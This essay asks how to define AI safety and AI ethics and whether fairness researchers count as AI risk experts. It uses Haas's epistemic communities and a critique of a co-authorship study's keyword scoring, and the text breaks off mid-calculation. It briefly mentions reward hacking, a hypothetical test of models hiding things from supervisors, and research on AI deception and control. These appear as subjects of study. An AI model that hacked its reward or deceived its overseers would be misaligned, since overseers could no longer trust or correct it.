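# Do AI ethics and fairness researchers count as AI risk experts?

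## AI safety, AI ethics and the idea of an expert community

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI safety, in its narrower and more common sense, deals with severe harm from highly capable systems that people misuse or that escape human control. AI ethics deals with bias, fairness, labour, privacy, transparency and accountability, both in AI systems and in the institutions that use them. The fields have different origins, and their members often disagree about which harms deserve attention first. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which puts both groups under the heading "Responsible AI", describes governments worldwide as looking to them for guidance.

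The division becomes a practical problem when somebody has to list "AI risk experts". Suppose one candidate audits hiring software. She feeds it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and counts how often it picks the man. She studies a harm from AI, but she has never written about AI systems escaping control and may well think the subject a distraction. Whether she belongs on the list depends on its purpose and on how one defines an expert community.

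### Where the two fields come from

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if someone built a machine far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He argued that because the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, people had to work out how to align such a machine with human interests before building it.

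In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues turned the worry into an engineering agenda with the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It set out five problems:

- negative side effects: a system does damage on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking: it collects its reward by a route the designers never intended;
- scalable oversight: people must supervise a system whose work they cannot check in full;
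- safe exploration: it has to learn by trial and error without a disastrous trial;
- distributional shift: it meets conditions unlike those it trained on.

None of these five problems requires a superintelligence, and engineers can study them all on ordinary systems. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless connect several of them to older philosophical worries. For instance, they link negative side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else. They also see a heavy influence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank existential risk among the top moral priorities.

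Much of this work grew up outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Safety papers appear at large machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, but also on web forums and in companies' technical reports.

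AI ethics has more academic origins than AI safety. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces it to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology get made. A typical project starts from a product already in use. In "Gender Shades" (2018), one of the best-known examples, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo of their face, and found it least accurate for darker-skinned women. The paper came out at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same year and also publishes some safety work.

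The words in FAccT's name describe the field reasonably well. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models, accountability researchers study who should be held responsible for a harm, both legally and within institutions, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. The auditor of hiring software clearly belongs to this field.

Because of the difference in publishing habits, a list of experts compiled only from specialist conferences would include many ethics researchers and relatively few safety researchers. For 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller collected 890 papers from FAccT and 583 from AIES. They collected 130 from SaTML, the only other specialist conference in their data, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

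These histories describe tendencies, and many people fit neither camp. Bristow and colleagues call the two camps stereotypes, which they describe only because people keep using them in public debate. They also trace AI safety back further than Bostrom, to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory.

### Haas's definition of an epistemic community

Much of the argument about who belongs borrows, openly or not, from political science. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, wanted to explain how governments manage to coordinate policy on problems that their own officials do not understand well. Under uncertainty, he argued, officials turn to specialists, and the specialists' account of what causes what then shapes each state's idea of its own interest. He called a group of specialists with this kind of influence an epistemic community: a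 network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They must, however, have four things in common:

1. Shared values, which give them a reason to act at all.
2. Shared causal beliefs, that is, beliefs about what produces a harm and so about which action would prevent it.
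3. Shared tests of validity, their own standards for judging whether a claim in the field holds up.
4. A common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the same problems in the conviction that human welfare will gain from them.

The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer are one of Haas's cases. They thought the layer was worth protecting for everyone's sake, and they believed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. They judged claims by the measurements and models of atmospheric science, and they wanted governments to restrict the gases. Haas notes that even atmospheric scientists on a company's payroll held to their scientific beliefs when these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs.

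Haas distinguishes such communities from other groups by the kinds of belief their members share. His "principled beliefs" are the values in the first criterion.

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Values shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Values not shared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

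In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but a subgroup such as the Keynesians may form an epistemic community because its members apply a common body of theory to projects they all favour. By the same reasoning, machine learning researchers as a whole are a profession. They share training and techniques, but some want to build powerful systems as fast as possible while others want to stop.

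The difficulty with AI lies in the top row of the table. If safety and ethics researchers all want to prevent harm from AI but disagree about what causes it, a list that merges the two groups belongs in the top right-hand cell with the social movements, even if everyone on it is an expert.

Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. He illustrates this test with the management of whaling, where the epistemic community was the cetologists, scientists who study whales. The managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. The test is demanding for any group, and it is hard to apply to one whose main predictions concern systems that do not exist yet.

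### Why one more name can dissolve the group

Haas credits epistemic communities with influence partly because their members agree. He observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, issues tend to be resolved "less on their technical merits than on their political ones". An official has little room to choose when every adviser gives the same causal explanation, but can pick the more convenient one when they offer two.

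The theory makes predictions about cohesive groups, and whether a group is cohesive depends on who is counted as a member. If forty fairness researchers who think the danger lies elsewhere are added to a group of forty AI safety researchers who agree on what makes AI dangerous, the combined group is no longer an epistemic community, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Haas suggests looking for members among the respected experts whose names recur on the delegation lists of intergovernmental meetings, or who draft the background reports, and then telling members from non-members by checking whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. That is reasonable for tracing the influence of a group already known to exist. But if a study admits people because they agree, its finding that AI risk experts agree only reflects how it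 chose them.

Haas allows for disagreement within an expert community. New information can set off debates among members, often intense ones, through which they work out a new consensus. Adler (1992) goes further. He studied the American arms control specialists whose ideas gave rise to the regime limiting anti-ballistic missiles, and he describes their community as several factions that shared common ground against various intellectual and policy rivals.

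Safety and ethics researchers might count as a single expert community under Adler's looser standard. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes both groups alongside a common rival, the accelerationists, who see AI as a leap for civilisation and regulation as premature. According to Bristow and colleagues, both groups doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals.

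Haas, however, applied a stricter reading to a similar case. Several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with the ecologists who were trying to control pollution in the Mediterranean. Haas classed them as outside allies because they shared only some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns. If he was right, a jointly signed letter or a common policy proposal is weak evidence that two groups form one community. The stricter reading seems better for AI, at least as a starting point, because it leaves open to investigation whether the groups share causal beliefs. Adler's reading can be applied later if the differences turn out to be small.

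### What the list is for

A scholar who wants to know whether an AI risk community exists should sample a wider group than the people they suspect belong to it. Because the scholar is testing whether these people agree, they can't use agreement to decide whom to include. The sample should include someone who audits hiring software, even if she turns out to be outside the community, because her answers help locate its boundary.

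A survey raises a different problem, because its sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws respondents, determines whose opinion the percentages describe. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. This finding describes a profession, in Haas's sense of the word. It does not show what people who study AI risk for a living think, and they are too small a part of the profession to move its average much.

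In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts directly about catastrophe ("P(doom)" is slang for its probability) and found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Understanding the arguments may make people worry more, or it may equally be that people who already worry are the ones who read the literature. Either way, a pollster who required familiarity with AI safety concepts as proof of expertise would get a more worried sample.

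Advisory panels need members with a range of expertise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis's argument that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. For AI, they recommend several complementary reports with varied contributors, because states differ in their priorities and expertise. A panel without anyone who knows about discrimination in hiring might reach consensus sooner, but it could not advise a labour ministry on that subject.

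Some documents mix these purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to summarise points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide. Readers of such a document have to ask which researchers had a chance to disagree.

### Being an expert and belonging to a field

An AI risk expert is someone who knows a lot about a risk that AI poses, while an AI safety researcher is a member of a field with its own conferences, forums, funders and vocabulary. Part of the confusion comes from treating the two terms as synonyms. The hiring auditor is an expert on the risk that software will screen out qualified people because of their sex or race, and she need not be an AI safety researcher in this narrower sense. Someone who has spent ten years on reward hacking has no special knowledge of employment discrimination, so an employer worried about biased software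 would do better to ask the auditor.

Haas's definition requires members of an epistemic community to have the four shared features as well as recognised expertise, so a person can be a recognised expert without being a member. Membership also does not mean that someone is right. Haas says that he is concerned with the political influence of these groups rather than the correctness of their advice, and that the knowledge they supply is accepted belief, which may or may not be correct. Leaving ethics researchers out of an epistemic community is therefore not a judgement on their competence, although readers will usually interpret their absence from a list headed "experts" as one.

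### Three possible answers

A narrow definition of AI risk experts includes only AI safety researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* comes close to this definition in practice, since it studies AI safety as one epistemic community and treats AI ethics as a parallel group outside the study. However, it does not claim that ethics researchers lack expertise. The narrow definition gives a study a fairly coherent group to work with, but the results are misleading if the study presents them as the views of "AI risk experts" in general.

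The wide boundary counts researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics as AI risk experts. The simplest argument for it starts from an account of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *What Is AI Safety?*. On this account, any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems belongs to the field, so a researcher who audits hiring systems qualifies. But counting people as experts in this way gives no reason to expect them to agree, so an average of their opinions may not match anyone's view.

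On the two-community reading, safety and ethics researchers are both experts on AI risk and form two separate epistemic communities. Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship gives this reading some support, because it found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. But Haas's criteria concern beliefs, and two groups could work separately and still believe much the same things. It is also possible that one of the two is an epistemic community and the other is a looser collection of disciplines. Ethics is more likely to be the looser collection, since it has roots in computer science, critical theory and law.

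Bristow and colleagues would object to all three answers because opinion divides into more than two camps. People who agree about existential risk disagree about open-source models, whether intelligence can be quantified, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology. Anyone who adopts the two-community reading also has to decide how to classify a researcher who audits hiring software one year and works on the oversight of advanced systems the next.

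## Choosing a definition of AI safety and seeing whom it admits

Anyone who compiles a list of AI risk experts must first decide what AI safety is. The hiring auditor belongs to the field under some current definitions but not others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge research. It also affects whom outsiders treat as an expert and invite to political discussions.

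### The Safety Conception and its rivals

The simplest argument for the wide boundary rests on a definition of AI safety that the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, called the Safety Conception. Its only requirement is that a research project aim to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of the kind or size of the harm or whether the system exists yet. Studies of biased loan software and of how a superintelligent machine might seize resources both qualify.

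Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that their practice differs from it. They describe the mismatch using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are using, while its operative concept is the one that governs how they sort cases. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it, contains elements of both. It defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

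They find two operative concepts that conflict with the Safety Conception. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is the danger that powerful misaligned AI may pose to civilisation. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins an introduction to AI safety with machines that are much more intelligent than people and pursue goals that conflict with ours. On this conception, bias, privacy and economic harm are side issues.

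The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition must require engineering methods as well as a shared aim, since otherwise it would be the same as the Safety Conception. They find the idea in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped it would bring the ethics and safety communities together. It includes work from both sides of that division but not all of it, admitting many tests for bias and leaving out Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence.

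### The argument for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They judge each candidate by how well it explains what unites the field's standard research programmes and how well it helps to reduce harm from AI.

On explanation, they observe that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Work on adversarial robustness (keeping a system reliable when it is given inputs designed to break it) or interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs) has no special connection to catastrophe. A definition based on catastrophe would therefore exclude much of what people already call AI safety. It would also obscure causes that different harms share. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception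 would instead exclude the question of whether intelligent machines would have reasons to resist or harm people, because engineering methods are a poor way to answer it.

In their argument about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, one for each conception. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and officials consult whoever knows how to prevent it. In the community that follows the Catastrophic Conception, work on present or smaller harms starts at a disadvantage whatever its merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the gatekeeping that results. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that tied its results to future systems would get credit for safety research, and in practice the people who write that way are those who already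 accept the Catastrophic Conception. They also worry that companies could use a narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

One objection is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in the broader community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on them would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though the authors suspect it won't. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, that both kinds of research should appear in the same venues, and that political discussions of AI safety should include both kinds of researcher.

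The argument about explanation is good, at least against a strict version of the Catastrophic Conception. The argument about harm is weaker. It compares a community that ranks projects on merit with two that do not, so the first is bound to do better. No definition can make funders rank projects well, and a broadly defined field could still spend all its money on whichever harm was in the news. The argument also seems to depend on nobody else doing what AI safety leaves out. Patients lose little when cardiologists ignore cancer, because oncologists treat it. If AI ethics has its own conferences, funding and access to ministers, a narrow definition of AI safety does the public little harm. It does a lot of harm when a government sets up an "AI safety" panel and invites only people who use that label. The case for breadth is therefore much stronger for advisory panels than for academic studies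 of a research community.

### Does it admit too much?

A definition this broad might seem to take in every study of AI and society. Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny it, and give examples of research that would stay outside:

- questions about power and legitimacy, such as who has the right to make decisions with AI;
- explanations owed to people for their own sake, whether or not they prevent any harm;
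- accountability, so far as its main purpose is justice for people whom a system has already harmed;
- work on the good that AI might do, for instance through new forms of political representation.

This answers the charge of triviality, but much of the list could come from a FAccT conference programme. The Safety Conception includes the hiring auditor but may well exclude a colleague who studies whether rejected applicants have a right to an explanation. So a compiler who wants the wide boundary can't justify all of it with this definition.

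Labour economics counts as AI safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition if it aims to prevent harm from AI. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity at work. They cite research in which job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT was introduced, and posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. They recommend support for displaced workers and royalties for artists whose work companies use to train models. Their work qualifies because it aims to prevent these harms, but a study that measured the same fall in job posts out of curiosity about labour markets would not. Similarly, an article on liability rules that deter careless deployment would qualify, while one on who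 owns the copyright in an AI-generated picture probably would not.

The definition therefore admits only some researchers in AI law and labour economics, and it selects them by motive, which is a strange way to choose experts. The two economists know the same things, so a panel on jobs could use either of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own complaint about gatekeeping applies here too, because a new sentence in the introduction about preventing harm could move a paper into the field. Aim may be a reasonable test for a research project, but it seems better to choose people by which harms they know about.

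A broad definition may also make the word "safety" less useful. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, where safety commonly means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has spread to milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing, and to new kinds of concern, including both systemic injustice and existential risk. On their account, fairness researchers and superintelligence researchers both work on concerns that were added later, so neither group can easily claim the original meaning.

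Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the spread is good or bad overall. One benefit is that once "safety" can mean many things, developers have to spell out which harms they considered in their safety cases. These are structured arguments, used in industries such as nuclear power, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become too broad to use.

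The journalist Reed Albergotti (2024) makes the same complaint in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, where he asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. No single body could do all that well. But this is an objection to giving one organisation too many jobs, and a broad field can divide the work among specialists. Medicine covers everything from acne to cancer and still sets priorities, because doctors have separate ways to judge what is urgent. People who adopt a broad definition of AI safety also need a way to set priorities, which the definition does not supply.

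Some ethics researchers are uneasy about the word "safety", however broadly anyone defines it. In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, said AI safety covers threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that many people applauded the speech, but that it still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". A compiler who counts ethics researchers as AI safety experts may be giving them a label they would refuse.

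### The case for a narrow definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. The problems do differ in ways that affect the research. An auditor can count the applicants a lending system wrongly refused, then count again after the bank changes the system. Researchers who study loss of control are trying to prevent an event that has not happened and might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

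The skills also differ. The auditor needs statistics and some knowledge of discrimination law, while a researcher who tests for deception needs to know how training shapes what a model does. General competence in AI doesn't guarantee either set of skills, and many AI experts in Field's survey did not know basic safety concepts. Someone who wants forecasts about loss of control has good reason to ask people who have worked on it.

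The argument that people outside the field hear most often is about severity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said more bluntly that other issues no longer matter once everyone is dead. Silva and Oduro (2026) quote both men in *Whose Safety?* and object that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any measure that takes its victims seriously.

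Even if Hinton is right about the relative size of the threats, that is a reason to fund some work first and doesn't show that people who study the smaller harm lack expertise on AI risk. A strict severity test would also exclude many safety researchers. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition of safety to classify papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Another 72 per cent dealt with interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Many people do that work because they fear a catastrophe, and much catastrophe research appears outside conferences, so the figure of 28 doesn't show how many researchers care about the subject. A compiler who wants only catastrophe researchers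 will therefore have to look at why people do their work as well as at their topics.

The best case for a narrow definition keeps "AI safety" broad and gives the narrow subject its own name. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger held that "AI safety" should cover any safety issue from the use of AI, large or small, and used "existential safety" for the survival of humanity. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute, people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately included problems such as self-driving car crashes to make their own work look more respectable. By the same account, they later popularised "AI existential safety" to undo the dilution. But Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on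 an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that foundational work on AI safety always used a broad definition, and that the UK institute was the one trying to narrow it.

The Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, uses a narrow definition that is easy to apply. On its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, it offers funding for "AI existential safety research". Research on ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to deceive their human overseers qualifies, but work to stop software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race qualifies only if it forms part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The institute adds that it considers the excluded work valuable, so turning down an auditor on these grounds is a judgment about the fund's scope rather than her expertise.

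Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in *Risk of What?*. They would add only psychological harm to the traditional list of physical harms. They leave out systemic harms, such as the reinforcement of social inequality, because current safety methods can't deal with them. This at least gives a practical reason for the boundary, although the boundary would have to move if the methods improved.

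### What published safety research covers

The dispute over what AI safety has always meant is partly factual. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) addressed it in *AI Safety for Everyone* with a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They think that tying safety to existential risk drives away researchers who approach safety in other ways, misleads the public about what the field does, and provokes resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk.

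Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations outward from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or were too specific to one application to offer general lessons, which left 383 papers.

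Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) later reported in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older safety engineering and has never been only about existential risk.

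The review establishes that a large technical literature on safe and reliable AI has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence of how much of AI safety concerns extinction, because it largely leaves out the places where people discuss extinction most. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not cover web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that they included preprints only through citations. The word "robust" also brings in researchers who make classifiers tolerate bad data and may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Silva and Oduro put ordinary reliability research in a separate category, so much of the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review would not count as safety in their study.

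The review also does little to include ethics researchers, despite its title. None of its eight risk types is about labour or institutions that escape responsibility, although two include privacy violations and "accountability" recurs in the abstracts. The search terms partly explain this. The search would have missed a paper on unfair hiring software that never used "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords. Even if the search had found the paper, the rule against narrow applications might have excluded it. A definition can therefore cover many technical topics and still leave out most of FAccT.

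### Four studies, four definitions

The differences are easier to see with particular studies. Suppose that a compiler has four on the desk:

- A bias audit tests a commercial facial recognition product for unequal error rates, as "Gender Shades" did for software that guesses gender.
- A study of data workers interviews people who label violent images for AI companies about their pay, their contracts and their health.
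- A deception test gives a model a task on which it can score better by hiding something from its supervisor, and counts how often it does.
- A legal study examines who can force a company to submit its algorithm to an audit, and what happens if the company refuses.

The last column of the table uses the proposal by Fearnley and colleagues.

| Study | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | Physical and psychological harm |
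|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias audit** | In | Out | In | Out, unless errors could injure someone |
| **Data workers** | In | Out | In only as a hazard analysis | In for trauma, out for pay |
| **Deception test** | In | In | In | In if the deception could injure someone |
| **Audit enforcement** | Depends on its aim | In only for audits against catastrophe | Out | Out |

Research on the data workers qualifies under the Safety Conception because the definition covers harm from developing AI as well as from using it, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly mention harm to such workers. The legal study is the hardest to classify. It qualifies if its author wants audits to stop companies releasing harmful products, but probably not if she wants them to help people already harmed by an algorithm get justice, even if the two versions of the study differ only in the introduction.

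Silva and Oduro classified 67 papers on bias audits and 58 on labour and data work as ethics, and 14 on scheming and deception as safety. They put auditing papers in both categories, with 111 on audit methods, tools and access under ethics and 13 on auditing and third-party evaluation under safety.

All four definitions can include the deception test, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the compiler's definition from seeing it on a list. The bias audit and the study of data workers are much more informative. They also show that a definition may not treat all ethics researchers alike. The Engineering Conception admits the auditor more readily than the interviewer, while a definition that includes psychological harm may do the reverse.

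### How to recognise a bad definition

The most common mistake is to apply a broad definition narrowly. For example, an institute might announce a survey of "experts on the risks of AI" but invite only people who have published on loss of control. In practice, the invitation list then determines who counts as an expert, just as the search terms determine which work counts in a literature review.

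Some documents use "safety" too loosely for anyone to apply the term. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as using safety in a way that seems to cover everything from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity. It calls safety a "boundary object", which different groups can work on together while each interprets it in its own way. Such vagueness helps people agree on a text, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to send the hiring auditor a questionnaire.

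A definition can also change without anyone announcing it. In early 2025, the US and UK governments began to treat AI safety mainly as a matter of security. *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (Axios, 2025) reports experts' view that the move could be risky, depending on how leaders ended up defining safety. A narrower approach might leave out bias. A survey that samples "AI safety experts" before and after such a change may record a shift in opinion when the only change is in who counts as an expert.

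The compiler can catch most of these faults by writing down a few borderline studies before drawing up the list and deciding from the definition's wording alone whether each belongs. Once the list is finished, the compiler can check whether it includes people who do such work. If bias auditors fit the definition but none are listed, the compiler should either add some or publish the narrower definition that actually produced the list.

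## Building the list of experts from publications, collaborations and survey samples

Definitions of AI safety and AI ethics describe research, so anyone compiling a list of experts has to decide how to get from the research to the people. One method is to collect papers, decide which ones fit the definition and list their authors. Another is to send a questionnaire to everyone on an existing list, such as the people who spoke or published at certain conferences. Both methods involve technical choices that look minor, such as how to handle a person who fits two categories, but can change the result as much as the definition does.

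### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

In their co-authorship study, Roytburg and Miller had to sort thousands of people into safety and ethics groups before they could measure how separately the two groups work.

They began with the 102,329 papers that twelve venues published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues are general AI and machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five cover natural language processing, and three are specialist conferences (FAccT, AIES and SaTML). They left out preprints, which authors post online before peer review, so their data include little of the safety research that appears only on forums or in company reports.

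Next they wrote two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics, drawing on published surveys of each field. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "corrigibility" and "interpretability", and the ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "labor rights" and "deepfakes". The 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword went through to the next stage. On a test set of papers whose field was already known, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers but only 80 per cent of the ethics papers. The false positive rates were 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics.

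To remove papers that the keywords had wrongly matched, Roytburg and Miller had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and judge whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113, so the filter seems to work well. But it could not recover ethics papers that the keywords had missed, which tilts the data slightly towards safety.

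Each remaining paper then got a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety keywords matched}}{\text{safety keywords matched} + \text{ethics keywords matched}}$$

A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Roytburg and Miller combined the scores of each author's papers and labelled the authors the same way.

Suppose the hiring auditor writes an abstract that contains "algorithmic bias", "gender bias" and "disparate impact". Her paper scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. But the safety list includes the ordinary words "testing" and "validation". If she also mentions testing a commercial product, one of her four matched keywords is a safety keyword, so her score rises to 0.25 and the paper counts as mixed. The score depends only on keywords, so the language model doesn't correct this. The model also assigned every paper it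 kept to one of the two fields, and using that label would have avoided the problem.

The table gives the results. The row for authors with one paper comes from subtracting the last row from the one for all authors.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| **All authors** | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| **Authors with one paper** | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |
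| **Authors with two or more papers** | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between people using only the 4,564 authors in the last row, because the full network was too sparse to analyse.

### How an author becomes mixed

Only 9 per cent of authors with one paper are mixed, meaning they fit neither camp, compared with 51 per cent of those with two or more. The study's main claims rest on the second group, where mixed authors outnumber each camp. This does not fit well with the picture of two separate fields.

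Part of the explanation is the rule itself, which labels an author mixed on the basis of a single stray keyword. A researcher with twenty papers on reward hacking, one of which mentions hate speech in its abstract, gets the same label as someone who divides her time equally between the two fields. The more papers people write, the more chances they have to lose a pure label. About 9.5 per cent of the papers are mixed. If these were spread among authors at random, someone with five papers would have a 39 per cent chance of having written at least one, and someone with ten papers a 63 per cent chance. Mixed papers aren't spread at random, but the calculation shows how quickly a strict rule shrinks the pure categories as authors publish more.

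Stray keywords can't explain every mixed author, because someone who writes one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper also counts as mixed. Many of those people have probably done real work in both fields. In other cases, the papers may differ only in vocabulary. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, although Roytburg and Miller point out that both concern systems whose workings people can't see. The published totals don't show how many authors count as mixed for each reason.

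The keyword lists also determine how papers on AI governance are classified, a choice many compilers would want to make themselves. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, while "existential risk" and "AI arms race" are on the safety list. A paper on regulating AI to prevent human extinction is therefore classified as mixed, even if its author has never taken any interest in fairness.

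A compiler could use the same scores more sensibly, for instance by counting authors who score above 0.8 as safety researchers, those below 0.2 as ethics researchers, and only the rest as mixed. The author with twenty papers on reward hacking would then count as a safety researcher again. Any such cut-off is arbitrary, but the compiler can easily try several and see whether the conclusions change.

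### How separate the two groups are

In their main result, Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of links between co-authors join two members of the same group, a share known as homophily. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, this share would be about 50 per cent. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent lead to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2 per cent. Roytburg and Miller kept their main result when they published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026.

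They describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This can't be right under their own definitions. Pure safety authors have only written papers that score 1, and pure ethics authors have only written papers that score 0, so they can't have written a paper together. If the calculation had left out mixed authors, homophily would have been 100 per cent.

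The reported percentages make it possible to work out what probably happened. Let *S* be the number of links within safety, *E* the number within ethics, and *X* the number between them. Then:

$$\frac{S}{S+X} = 0.735 \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx 2.77X \qquad\qquad \frac{E}{E+X} = 0.682 \;\Rightarrow\; E \approx 2.14X$$

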